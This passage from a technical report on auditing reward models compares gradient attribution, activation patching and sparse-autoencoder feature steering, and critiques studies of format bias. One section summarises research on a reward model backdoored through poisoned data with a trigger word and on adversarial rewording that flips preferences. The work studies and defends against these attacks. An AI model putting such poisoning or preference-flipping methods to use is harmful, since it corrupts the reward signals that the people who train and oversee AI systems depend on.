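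*Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, builds attribution graphs on a replacement model. It replaces the MLPs with a trained cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For each text, the method fixes the attention patterns and norm scales at their values in the original model, and adds error nodes so that the output matches. The input to each feature is then a weighted sum of earlier features, so the connection strengths are exact, but only for the replacement model. Tracing the graph takes about one backward pass per node, and training the transcoder beforehand takes much more compute.

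The graph can still be wrong about the original model, whose MLPs may compute the same outputs differently, so the auditor needs to check it by intervening on the original. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out more in a reward model, where everything before the last token affects the score through attention. If headings raise the score by changing which parts of the answer the last token attends to, the graph includes the effect of this change but not how the headings caused it. A preference pair also produces two graphs over different tokens, and the auditor has to work out which differences between them explain the difference in reward.

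### The gap between contribution and patching

Nadaf compared direct contributions with patching effects by noising all 64 attention and MLP blocks on the first preference pair of each quality. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a block's contribution and the size of its patching effect, with p-values in brackets.

| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (0.0002) | −0.282 (0.024) |
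| Correctness | −0.255 (0.042) | +0.125 (0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (0.598) | +0.075 (0.556) |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

This doesn't test attribution patching, because the contributions are projections on w_r and involve no gradient. Three pairs per model is also a very small sample. The p-values treat the 64 blocks of one pair as independent observations, and we can't infer from them what would happen on another pair. A single extreme block can also distort the ordinary correlation, which is +0.42 for ArmoRM on correctness, while the rank correlation is only +0.125.

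The patching results raise further doubts because they don't match the components' contributions. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.60 for layer 31, 1.90 for layer 30 and 0.91 for layer 29) but had patching effects near zero. The largest patching effects came from the start of the model, with 30.31 for the MLP in layer 0, 11.53 for the MLP in layer 1 and 6.09 for attention in layer 0. Nadaf explains this by redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate for a missing late MLP but nothing can make up for a missing early layer.

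This explanation can't work for the last MLP. Only the final norm and the linear head come after it, so no later component can compensate. Replacing its output at the last token must change the score by the difference in its contribution, apart from the effect of the norm. I suspect the problem is that the library copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter answer. If the chosen answer is longer, the patch stops before its last token, and the last MLP's output at any other token can't affect the score. The measured effect would then be zero however much that MLP contributes.

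The same rule may inflate the early effects. The first MLP mainly processes the identity of each token. Position 150 might hold "and" in one answer and "bicycle" in the other, so a patch there leaves the model with a mix of the two texts. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times Skywork's average reward difference for helpfulness, 6.4. A patch that only removed the preference should lower the reward by about that difference, so an effect this large suggests that the patched answer scored far below the rejected one.

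Direct contributions are still no substitute for interventions, but we don't know how much the two differ in reward models, and nobody has measured the difference this way for SAE features. A better test would use at least a hundred pairs of texts, where the two texts in each pair have the same length and differ in a word or two, so that each patch replaces a token's activation with that of the matching token.

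### Gradients against real edits

Guo and colleagues ran a much larger test, on language models. They used GPT-2, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a published SAE at one middle layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving the last letter of a word and subtracting two-digit numbers. The output was the log probability of the correct answer.

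They compared two predictions of the effect of changing a feature. One is the average gradient along the feature's decoder direction. The other comes from a probe, which regresses the output on the feature's score at the last token across similar prompts. The probe represents what an auditor might infer from correlations. For each task they picked the ten features with the largest probe coefficients, which gave 380 combinations of feature and task across the four models. They then steered each feature up and down by a quarter of a standard deviation of its score.

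The gradient predicted the right sign in all 380 cases, and its typical prediction was within 0.1% of the real effect. The probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. This was an easy test for the gradient, because the steps changed the probability of the answer by a median of only 0.02% to 0.09%, and nearly any smooth function is approximately linear over such a short distance.

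Larger steps are more informative. At ten standard deviations, the gradient still had the right sign in 379 of the 380 cases, and in 712 of 756 when a statistical importance test had picked the features. Guo and colleagues also scaled steps to each feature's maximum activation on the test prompts. When they moved a feature by that amount, the gradient had the right sign in 93% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and on how they picked the features, and its estimate was off by more than half in 4% to 24%. At five times the maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half in 39% to 74% of cases.

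The gradient also gets worse at picking the strongest feature as steering steps get larger. Across 28 combinations of model and task, it identified the feature with the largest response per unit of steering in all 28 with steps of one standard deviation, in 16 with steps of one maximum activation, and in 5 with steps of five times the maximum activation. Guessing would be right in about 3.

Ablation is closer to what an auditor would do. The gradient predicted the sign of a single feature's ablation effect in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect. Predicted and actual effects correlated above 0.94 on GPT-2 and Llama, but only at about 0.6 on the two Gemma models. The gradient is therefore fairly reliable for the sign of an effect, but sometimes gives only a rough estimate of its size.

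The probe correctly predicted the sign of the ablation effect in only 17% to 35% of cases. This overstates how often it gets the sign wrong, because the probe reads only the last token and predicts no change if the feature is inactive there, which counts as a miss. Under steering, between 21% and 50% of the probe coefficients had the wrong sign, depending on the model, but noise in the coefficients would produce many of these errors. Guo and colleagues therefore also counted only the cases in which both the coefficient and the gradient were clearly different from zero. The signs disagreed in 22 of 80 such cases among the features with large coefficients, and in 27 of 141 among those from the importance test. These error rates are still far too high for an auditor who wants to know whether a feature raises or lowers the reward.

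Like the probe, the direct decomposition misses features that are active only on earlier tokens. In 213 of the 756 cases, the gradient predicted a noticeable effect from ablating a feature that was inactive on the last token, where its direct contribution would be zero. The share of such cases could well be higher in reward models, where an answer may run to hundreds of tokens.

Predictions can be accurate for single features and still be wrong for a group. In one of their examples, the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the two single features they tested had effects close to the predicted ones. They also ablated two sets of ten features on that prompt. The summed predictions for these sets were +0.176 and +0.316 standard deviations of log probability, but the real effects were −0.142 and −0.066.

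Guo and colleagues' results are compatible with Nadaf's, because a gradient includes effects that pass through later layers, which a projection on w_r leaves out. But they tested short prompts and measured the probability of a known answer. Ablating a feature across a long answer changes many more tokens at once, so a linear estimate may be less accurate for a reward.

### Why the linear estimate fails

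Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ask where the error comes from. They expand the true effect one term further:

Δ = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change. Suppose the reward depends on a Markdown feature's activation z as r = 2z − z²/4, and z = 4. The reward is 4, and ablating the feature would reduce it to 0. But the slope at z = 4 is 2 − 4/2 = 0, so attribution patching predicts no effect. The second derivative is −½ and δ is −4, so the extra term is ½ × (−½) × 16 = −4, which matches the true change. The correction fails on the earlier example with min(1, f₁ + f₂), because the second derivative is also zero once the reward has levelled off.

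The error in gradient estimates of patching effects comes mainly from how later layers respond to the change, rather than from the patched component's own nonlinearity, which earlier fixes concentrated on. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's own and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

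Computing H in full is impossible for a large model, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. The auditor computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result, which adds one backward pass. When a patch is so large that one correction overshoots, the auditor can divide it into K smaller steps and correct each. The remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

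The experiments cover attention heads, neurons and MLP outputs in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model has to choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
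|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

The last column has gaps because moving each head along its own path would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. Zhang and Wang's headline figure, an error reduction of up to 82%, comes from Llama on names. The same method reduced Llama's error by only 8% on facts. The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia.

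Integrated gradients applied to one component at a time should approach the true patching effect as the number of steps grows, and so should the multi-step correction. Unexpectedly, on the factual tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the two methods agree to within 0.1 points but are both about 40 points from the true effect. Both methods are designed to account for curvature, so curvature is unlikely to explain the error. The cause may be something else, such as a mismatch between what the estimates and the patches change.

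Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag unreliable estimates. Their reliability score divides the size of the term by the size of the first-order estimate, so a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But this flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that far off.

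I doubt the correction or the score is worth computing for an audit. Attribution patching covers all components with one backward pass, but the second-order term needs separate passes for each component. Activation patching needs only one forward run per component and has no approximation error, so an auditor who distrusts an estimate can run the ablation instead.

A less compute-intensive way to use exact runs is to measure the error in a few estimates and use it to correct the rest. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components, some with large estimates and some with small ones. They take the median difference between the true effect and the estimate, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B,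 with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The correction works when most of the errors have the same sign.

The gains were larger for averages over many prompts, which are closer to what an audit reports. On factual completion, a correction learned for each attention head from earlier prompts cut the error in estimates of the head's average effect by 75% to 79%. Nobody has tried this on reward models, but the procedure would be the same with SAE features in place of heads.

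In some models, the estimates may be too inaccurate to be worth correcting. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in networks that control robots from images and written instructions. In one, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest positive estimate was for changes to directions in the instruction, but their true effect was negative.

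### When to run the intervention

An auditor can use gradients to choose which features to test, provided they have checked the gradients on the reward model in question. They should measure any effect they report with an actual intervention of the same kind and size as the one in the claim. For example, the claim "Ablating this feature lowers the reward difference by half a point" requires ablating the feature on both answers, over many pairs.

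With 200 preference pairs, gradients for the whole dictionary take 400 forward and backward passes. The auditor can then ablate a sample of about 100 features, some with large estimates and some with small ones, and compare the measured effects with the gradient estimates. If the signs mostly agree, the auditor can use the estimates to choose a shortlist; otherwise, the auditor should choose features by candidate score. Ablating a shortlist of 50 features on all 400 answers takes another 20,000 forward passes, which is feasible for a model with 8 billion parameters.

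Some features need an ablation even if their estimates are small:

- A feature that is strongly active but has an estimate near zero may have reached a level at which the reward no longer rises.
- If the auditor plans to steer a feature beyond the highest activation it reaches on real text, the gradient is unreliable for that step, and so is an ablation.
- Features with similar labels may be redundant, so the auditor should remove them together as well as one at a time.

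Redundancy between features matters most when the audit finds no effect. Before reporting that formatting doesn't affect a reward model's scores, the auditor should ablate all the formatting features at once, because redundant features can each look irrelevant when ablated alone.

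## Steering features and measuring the change in reward

An auditor can use gradient estimates to choose which features to test, then steer each one and record how the score changes. Steering takes a few lines of code, but it often changes more than the chosen feature, and in some published results it is unclear which change affected the score.

### Choosing an edit and a strength

After picking the features, the auditor chooses which tokens to edit. Editing every token of the answer captures the feature's whole effect, including what attention carries from earlier tokens to the last one, which editing only the last token would miss. Editing the prompt as well can change how the model processes the question, so the score may change for reasons unrelated to the answer.

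The auditor can edit a feature with activation z_i and decoder direction d_i in three ways:

| Edit | New activation | Vector added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Add an amount α | z_i + α | α d_i |
| Fix at a value c | c | (c − z_i) d_i |
| Multiply by k (ablation is k = 0) | k z_i | (k − 1) z_i d_i |

With preference pairs, addition has a drawback. It changes both answers by the same vector, so at the last layer, ignoring the norm, the change cancels:

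w_r · (h⁺ + α d_i) − w_r · (h⁻ + α d_i) = w_r · (h⁺ − h⁻)

Adding a feature can show that it raises scores. To measure how much of a preference depends on the feature, the auditor should ablate it, or fix it at one value, in both answers.

The auditor then rescores the answers at several steering strengths and plots the scores. Suppose a Markdown feature has activation 4 on the Markdown version of an answer and 0 on the plain version, and never exceeds 6 on real text. The auditor multiplies the activation by k in both versions and records the Markdown bonus, which is the Markdown version's score minus the plain version's.

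| k | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the Markdown version | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Markdown bonus | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.58 | −0.40 |

Setting k = 1 leaves the activation unchanged, so the bonus must equal its original value, which checks the code. Ablation lowers the bonus by 0.30. At k = 3 the activation is twice its maximum on real text, and the bonus turns negative. An auditor who tested only k = 3 would wrongly report that the model penalises Markdown.

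### Dose-response curves for concept directions

Nadaf plots similar curves for the six concept directions described earlier, which come from contrasting pairs of texts rather than an SAE. The strength α ranges from −2 to 2, and the slope of a fitted line gives the effect of one unit. On Skywork, one unit of the agreement direction raised the reward by 1.00. The slopes for the other five concepts were 0.91 for verbosity, 0.85 for helpfulness, 0.83 for formality, 0.77 for confidence and 0.71 for hedging. On ArmoRM, whose reward units are much smaller, the slopes ranged from −0.003 to +0.008.

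Steering toward confidence and steering toward hedging both raised Skywork's score, even though the two concepts are nearly opposite. The two directions probably share a component unrelated to either concept, such as the general quality of the texts used to extract them. Subtracting the average of the six directions from each one and replotting the curves would show how much of each slope comes from the named concept.

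Adding the directions for confidence, verbosity and agreement raised Skywork's scores, but when Nadaf compared pairs of texts, Skywork on average gave lower scores to the more confident, the longer and the more sycophantic answers. Nadaf used only two or three pairs per trait, which is too few to determine which result is right. Still, the conflict shows why an auditor shouldn't treat a reward that rises with steering as evidence that the model rewards the trait in real text.

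### Separating the feature from the reconstruction error

To ablate a set S of features and leave everything else alone, the auditor subtracts their parts from the original activation:

h_edit = h − Σ z_i d_i (summing over the features in S)

Many implementations do something different. They encode h, set the chosen features to zero, decode the rest, and put the result in place of h. Since ĥ = h − e, where e is the reconstruction error, this gives

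h_swap = ĥ − Σ z_i d_i = h − e − Σ z_i d_i

The swap removes the features and the reconstruction error together. Write D(h) for the reward difference of a pair with its original activations, and D(ĥ) and D(h_swap) for the difference after replacing the activations of both answers. The total change then splits into two parts:

D(h_swap) − D(h) = [ D(h_swap) − D(ĥ) ] + [ D(ĥ) − D(h) ]

The first bracket is the effect of ablating the features. The second is the effect of the SAE's error, which doesn't depend on which features the auditor picked. For the two invented SAEs compared earlier, the second bracket was −0.08 at layer 8 and −0.40 at layer 24, out of a Markdown bonus of 0.50. At layer 24, an auditor could easily mistake the SAE's error for a large effect of the features.

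An auditor who swaps activations therefore needs a control run that reconstructs the same layers and tokens but ablates nothing. If the edit covers several layers, the control must reconstruct all of them at once, because an error at one layer changes the input to the next SAE. Even then, the first bracket measures the effect of ablation in a model that runs on reconstructions, which may differ from the effect in the original model. Keeping the error, as in h_edit, avoids both problems.

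A second control ablates other features from the same layers. These features should be active about as often as the chosen ones and have about the same average size of z_i d_i. Features picked at random are often inactive, so ablating them does nothing, and any real effect looks large by comparison.

### SteerRM's results on RM-Bench

Sun and colleagues ran the largest test of feature ablation on existing reward models. Their method, SteerRM, uses the swap just described to ablate the ten features with the highest candidate scores on 500 synthetic pairs of Markdown and plain text, typically at three to five layers. It does not change the model's weights and adds 10% to 15% overhead to scoring.

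They measured the effect on RM-Bench, a set of prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, with correct and incorrect answers in several styles. The benchmark has three splits: Easy, where the correct answer has richer formatting; Normal, where both answers are formatted alike; and Hard, where the incorrect answer has richer formatting. A model whose preferences didn't depend on formatting would be about equally accurate on all three, so the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard measures format bias.

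The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the intervention. The first six models are based on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-2-2B.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
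| Base-RM | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| Instruct-RM | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |
| GRM (Gemma) | 87.6 → 83.3 | 68.2 → 68.1 | 39.1 → 44.8 | 65.0 → 65.4 |

Across the six Llama models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy. We would expect both changes if the intervention removed part of a formatting bonus, since the bonus raises accuracy on Easy and lowers it on Hard. Accuracy on Normal fell in all six models, by 1.0 point on average. The six models are not fully independent, because QRM and URM both started from Skywork reward models.

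In Sun and colleagues' experiments, SteerRM reduced the average gap between Easy and Hard from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained, although they say the method eliminates format-based differences. Ablating more features narrowed the gap further on Skywork, where average accuracy peaked at about 72.1% with 30 features. The remaining bias may depend on other features, layers after layer 9, or the special tokens that SteerRM leaves unedited.

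### Whether higher accuracy shows the mechanism

A gain on Hard alone is weak evidence that an edit improved the reward model. An edit that erased everything the model knew about the answers would move accuracy to about 50% on every split, so a model that started at 34% on Hard would gain 16 points. Something similar happened when Sun and colleagues applied a comparison method to Tulu. Accuracy on Hard rose from 33.9% to 44.4%, a slightly larger gain than SteerRM's, while average accuracy fell to 49.0%.

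SteerRM's accuracy on Normal hardly moved, which rules out this explanation. It is harder to say how much of the change comes from the ten features, because Sun and colleagues don't report a run with reconstruction alone or one with other features ablated. Reconstruction at a single layer shifted Skywork's scores enough to change some preferences. If the reconstruction loses information about formatting, it could account for part of the narrowing.

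The choice of features seems to matter, though the evidence is indirect. When Sun and colleagues picked the features from 100 synthetic pairs instead of 500, the gain on Hard fell from 9.2 points to 1.4, although most of the features stayed the same. With features from 50 pairs, accuracy on Normal dropped by 4.6 points. But a different list of features can also change which layers the SAEs reconstruct, so these comparisons don't separate the two causes either.

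Selecting the features from 500 RM-Bench pairs gave a larger gain on Hard, 13.2 points, but the same benchmark was then used to test them. A more direct test would compare the score gap between Markdown and plain versions of new answers before and after ablation, but the paper reports only accuracies.

Sun and colleagues also tried the method on politeness, using 200 plain-text pairs in mathematics and code. A language model inserted phrases such as "glad to help" into the incorrect answers. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, a net loss of nine pairs, and ablating politeness features raised it to 66.0%, a net gain of ten. Sun and colleagues don't report accuracy on the original pairs after ablation. If ablation also raised accuracy there, it would have done so for some reason other than reduced politeness bias.

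### Using Skywork's features in other models

Llama Scope gives every Llama-based reward model the same dictionary, so Sun and colleagues could ablate Skywork's ten features in the other five reward models. Accuracy on Hard rose by 1.3 to 28.4 points in all five, but average accuracy fell in four of the five.

Tulu had the largest gain on Hard, from 33.9% to 62.3%, compared with 44.2% using its own features. But its accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal, and its average fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. The model now scores higher on Hard than on Easy, so the intervention has overshot and left it with a mild preference for plain answers.

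Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses these features to judge clarity and structure. That could explain some of the loss, but it doesn't obviously explain the ten-point drop on Normal, where both answers have the same formatting. Reconstruction error may be part of the cause if Skywork's features are in layers that Llama Scope reconstructs less well for Tulu. One control run on Tulu would test this.

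Ablating the same dictionary features moves preferences in the same direction in several models, so these features probably carry formatting information in all of them. But the models' scores depend on that information to different degrees, so an auditor can't report an effect size measured in one model as the effect size for another.

### The comparison with a mean difference vector

Sun and colleagues compared SteerRM with a method that needs no SAE. At each target layer, they averaged the difference between the activations of Markdown and plain answers, and subtracted this vector while the model ran:

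h′ = h − v, where v = mean(h_markdown − h_plain)

Average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. The paper concludes that effective debiasing requires sparse features, because the mean difference mixes formatting with content.

The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because SteerRM reports only one strength for vector subtraction but five different numbers of features for its own method. On Skywork, subtracting the full vector gave 20.8% on Easy and 81.5% on Hard. This reversed the format bias and made it larger, which suggests that a smaller step might have removed it.

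Subtracting the mean difference at several layers makes overshooting more likely. Suppose formatting adds a vector u to the residual stream at layer 1, and later layers don't change it. The mean difference is then u at layers 1, 2 and 3, so subtracting it at all three removes 3u instead of u.

The method also subtracts v from plain answers, which had no Markdown to remove. Both answers in a pair move by the same vector, so to a first approximation the reward difference stays the same, as with adding α d_i. Whatever effect the subtraction has on preferences must come from the nonlinear parts of the model. A fairer alternative would remove only as much of the direction as each answer contains. With v̂ as v scaled to length 1 and h̄ as the average activation on plain answers,

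h′ = h − β ( v̂ · (h − h̄) ) v̂

Setting β = 1 removes an answer's excess along the direction, and β = 0 changes nothing. If Sun and colleagues had applied this method at one layer and chosen β on separate pairs, we would know whether SAE features do better than a single dense direction.

### Correcting preferences that flip

Small changes other than formatting can also reverse a preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) tests two SAE-based corrections on four reward models, against three kinds of change. In the first, a language model repeatedly rewords the parts of each answer to which the score is most sensitive, until the preference flips. The second appends a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. The third is a trigger word in the prompt, which reverses the preferences of a reward model trained on deliberately poisoned data.

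On a harmlessness dataset, rewording flipped 41.0% of the preferences that a Llama-based Skywork model had got right, and appended phrases flipped 36.0%. The trigger word flipped 92.5% in the poisoned model. The study treats every flip as an error because it assumes that people would still prefer the same answer, which is doubtful for some of the changes. An answer that ends by warning that it may be harmful gives readers a reason to rate it lower, and rewording until a preference flips will tend to select rewrites that changed the meaning.

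Both corrections use SAEs trained on the reward models themselves, with 16,384 features at layer 12. Feature steering picks the 200 features whose average activation rises most from original to changed text and multiplies them by −0.001, which is practically ablation. The second method, residual correction, leaves the activations alone and adds a term to the final score:

r_corrected = r + w · LayerNorm(z) + b

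Here z contains each feature's average activation over the answer, and LayerNorm rescales those averages. The researchers train w and b so that the correction restores the right order on changed pairs and stays near zero on original ones.

For the harmlessness data, the table shows the percentage of flipped preferences that each method restored and the percentage of preferences on the original pairs that stayed correct. Without correction, these figures are 0 and 100, because the study keeps only pairs that flipped.

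| Model and change | Steering: restored | Steering: kept | Correction: restored | Correction: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama), rewording | 29.5 | 85.8 | 20.5 | 93.8 |
| Skywork (Llama), phrases | 25.2 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| Skywork (Qwen), rewording | 44.0 | 76.8 | 33.3 | 93.5 |
| Skywork (Qwen), phrases | 60.5 | 74.8 | 95.2 | 93.9 |
| Beaver, rewording | 25.5 | 92.3 | 65.3 | 85.2 |
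| Beaver, phrases | 39.3 | 91.4 | 100.0 | 86.8 |
| Poisoned model, rewording | 35.4 | 84.8 | 26.6 | 98.1 |
| Poisoned model, phrases | 50.4 | 82.5 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| Poisoned model, trigger | 95.1 | 95.6 | 21.3 | 97.7 |

Residual correction is much better at undoing appended phrases, but its success is little evidence of how the reward model works. It is a separate predictor that reads the features and adjusts the final reward, so it could succeed even if the reward model made no use of those features. It also learned something specific to its training phrases, since on the Llama-based Skywork model it restored 81.3% of preferences with phrases from its training set and 68.7% with new ones.

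Steering does intervene in the model, and its strongest result is on the trigger word. But this method also replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which seems to cause much of the loss in other abilities. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy fell from 87.0% to between 80.4% and 81.4% after steering. The Qwen-based model's accuracy fell from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.8%. Each range covers four sets of 200 features, chosen separately for two kinds of change on two datasets. If ablating the features caused the losses, we would expect them to vary more across the four sets, unless the sets were nearly the same. The SAEs were trained on about 16 million tokens of harmlessness and helpfulness dialogues, so their reconstructions may well be poor on the mathematics and factual questions in RewardBench 2.

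The comparison method in this study also subtracts a mean difference vector. The researchers tested it at 1, 5, 10 and 15 times the full vector, which is better than testing a single strength, but they tried nothing below full strength. The results in their main table use a strength of 5.

### Averaging over a feature's values

Song and colleagues steer features in process reward models, but instead of ablating a feature, they average the score over its possible values. They assume a causal graph with three variables. X is the sequence of reasoning steps, Y is the score, and Z is a feature unrelated to correctness, such as a stock phrase. Z affects both the steps and the score, which makes it a confounder, a common cause that produces a misleading correlation. The standard remedy is the backdoor adjustment:

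E[ Y | do(X) ] = Σ_z E[ Y | X, Z = z ] P(Z = z)

The expression do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of observing it. In practice, the method sorts a feature's activations over all steps into bins, fixes the feature at the midpoint of each bin, decodes and rescores the step, and weights each score by the share of steps in that bin. Suppose a wrong step has a high value of the feature and a score of 0.90:

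| Value of the feature | Share of all steps | Score of this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The adjusted score is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ 0.64. If the score were linear in the feature, the result would equal the score with the feature fixed at its mean, so the procedure is close to ordinary mean replacement.

Song and colleagues tested it with two process reward models and three language models that wrote the solutions. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of models and datasets. On average, it rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of school problems. In one example, the score for a step that confused a triangle's area with its perimeter dropped from 0.813 to 0.618, and the search then found the right answer.

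Song and colleagues don't test the causal graph, and it fits the procedure badly. An SAE feature is computed from the text of the steps, so it is a mediator on the path from text to score, not a cause of the text. Fixing a mediator blocks part of the text's effect on the score, which is an improvement only if that part is unrelated to correctness. They rely on their t-test to establish this, but a feature that helps the model recognise valid algebra could pass that test if overrated mistakes often look like valid algebra.

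The graph also assumes that whoever labelled the training data gave higher scores to certain styles. This is plausible for human annotators, but one of the two reward models, Math-Shepherd, was trained on automatic labels based on whether a step can lead to the correct final answer. Such labels could still favour some phrases, for instance if those phrases are more common on easy problems, but Song and colleagues would have to show this.

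Their control with randomly picked features is better than the main comparisons in SteerRM or the instability study. It included the reconstruction step, so reconstruction alone doesn't explain the lower scores of overrated steps. However, they report this control only for changes in score, not for search accuracy. Averaging several rescored versions of a step could improve the choice of steps just by smoothing out noise. To rule this out, they would need to measure search accuracy with the same averaging over other, equally active features.

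### Activations that no text produces

A model's behaviour in a state that no text produces may be unrelated to its normal behaviour. Steering can create such a state even when the steered feature stays within its usual range. Suppose a heading feature and a list feature both have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.95. Setting headings to 2 and lists to 0 keeps each value within one standard deviation of its mean, but almost no real answer has that combination.

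The Mahalanobis distance measures this. For an edited activation h′, it is

m = √( (h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ) )

where μ is the mean of normal activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. With both features at 2, the distance is about 1.0. With headings at 2 and lists at 0, it is about 6.3. Ablating one of two features that usually occur together can therefore take the model further out of range than strengthening both.

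Nadaf's library uses this distance to flag suspicious patches, a method taken from *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). Nadaf describes an out-of-range patch as harmless if it has little effect on the output, and as pernicious if the effect is large, because the patch may have activated an unrelated mechanism. These labels are best treated as warnings, because a feature that really controls the reward also has a large effect when ablated, and a small total effect can hide large effects that cancel. The covariance is also difficult to estimate, since a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions needs well over 4,096 reference activations.

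Sun and colleagues argue that their edits stay coherent because the SAE decodes them. But a decoder accepts any combination of features, including ones that never occur together, so decoding doesn't keep the edited activation within the range of real text. It is safer to take the feature's value from a real answer, such as the plain version of the same text, and then check how far the edited activation is from those of real text.

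### Side effects on other features

Even an edit of normal size can change features that the auditor meant to leave alone, since later layers compute their own features from the edited activation. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four language models by adding one unit of the feature's decoder direction at the last token of a passage, then measured stability and collateral. Stability is the average absolute cosine between the effect on the output in each passage and the average effect, so it is 1 if steering always moves the output along the same line. Collateral is the number of features at a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

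Duan then tested whether these side effects can be predicted without steering. The predictors included how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features, how often the feature is active at the same time as them, and its direct effect on the output. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured numbers of disturbed features ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 across the four models.

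Using the predictions to choose features worked less consistently. On new passages, Duan compared features predicted to steer cleanly with features predicted to steer badly. In GPT-2 Small, the clean group had higher stability (0.61 against 0.54) and lower collateral (3.5 against 4.0). In Llama-3.1-8B, it had lower collateral (0.21 against 0.28) but no clear advantage in stability (0.22 against 0.21). The best single predictor also varied from model to model. An auditor would therefore have to steer a few hundred features in the model being audited before predicting the rest.

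The low stability in Llama-3.1-8B is a warning for audits of reward models built on it. Even features predicted to steer cleanly pushed the output in largely different directions in different passages. Duan didn't test reward models, whose output is a single number, but an auditor can adapt the measure. If Δr is the change in an answer's score after steering, then

consistency = | mean(Δr) | / mean( |Δr| )

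is 1 when every score moves the same way and 0 when the changes cancel. Changes of +1, +1, +1 and −1 have a mean of +0.5 and a consistency of 0.5. Reporting only the mean would hide the answer whose score fell.

The auditor should also check preferences that the feature isn't supposed to affect. One of the features in SteerRM's output responds to asterisks and dashes inside code comments, and ablating it could change how the model scores code. RM-Bench accuracy on code rose by 1.3 points on average across the six Llama models and fell by 1.8 points on Base-RM. These figures combine all three splits, so they mix any side effect with the intended change in format bias. Accuracy on the code pairs in the Normal split, where both answers have the same formatting, would show any side effect more clearly.

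## Confirming a finding by editing text and testing new prompts

A policy can change its reward only by writing different answers, so a steering effect matters for training only if some change in the text has a similar effect. If an auditor believes a feature represents Markdown or flattery, the next step is to add or remove Markdown or flattery in real answers and score them again.

### What a matching text effect adds

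Suppose an auditor thinks a reward model favours answers that thank the user, and that one feature is responsible. The auditor adds a line of thanks to an answer, and the score rises from 2.0 to 5.0 (these numbers are invented). This supports the text claim whatever the feature does. To connect the increase to the feature, the auditor checks that the new line activates it, then ablates it in both versions. If the scores are now 2.0 and 3.2, the gap has shrunk from 3.0 to 1.2, and ablation has closed

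1 − 1.2 / 3.0 = 60%

of it. The remaining 40% comes from other features that the new line activates, or from the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild.

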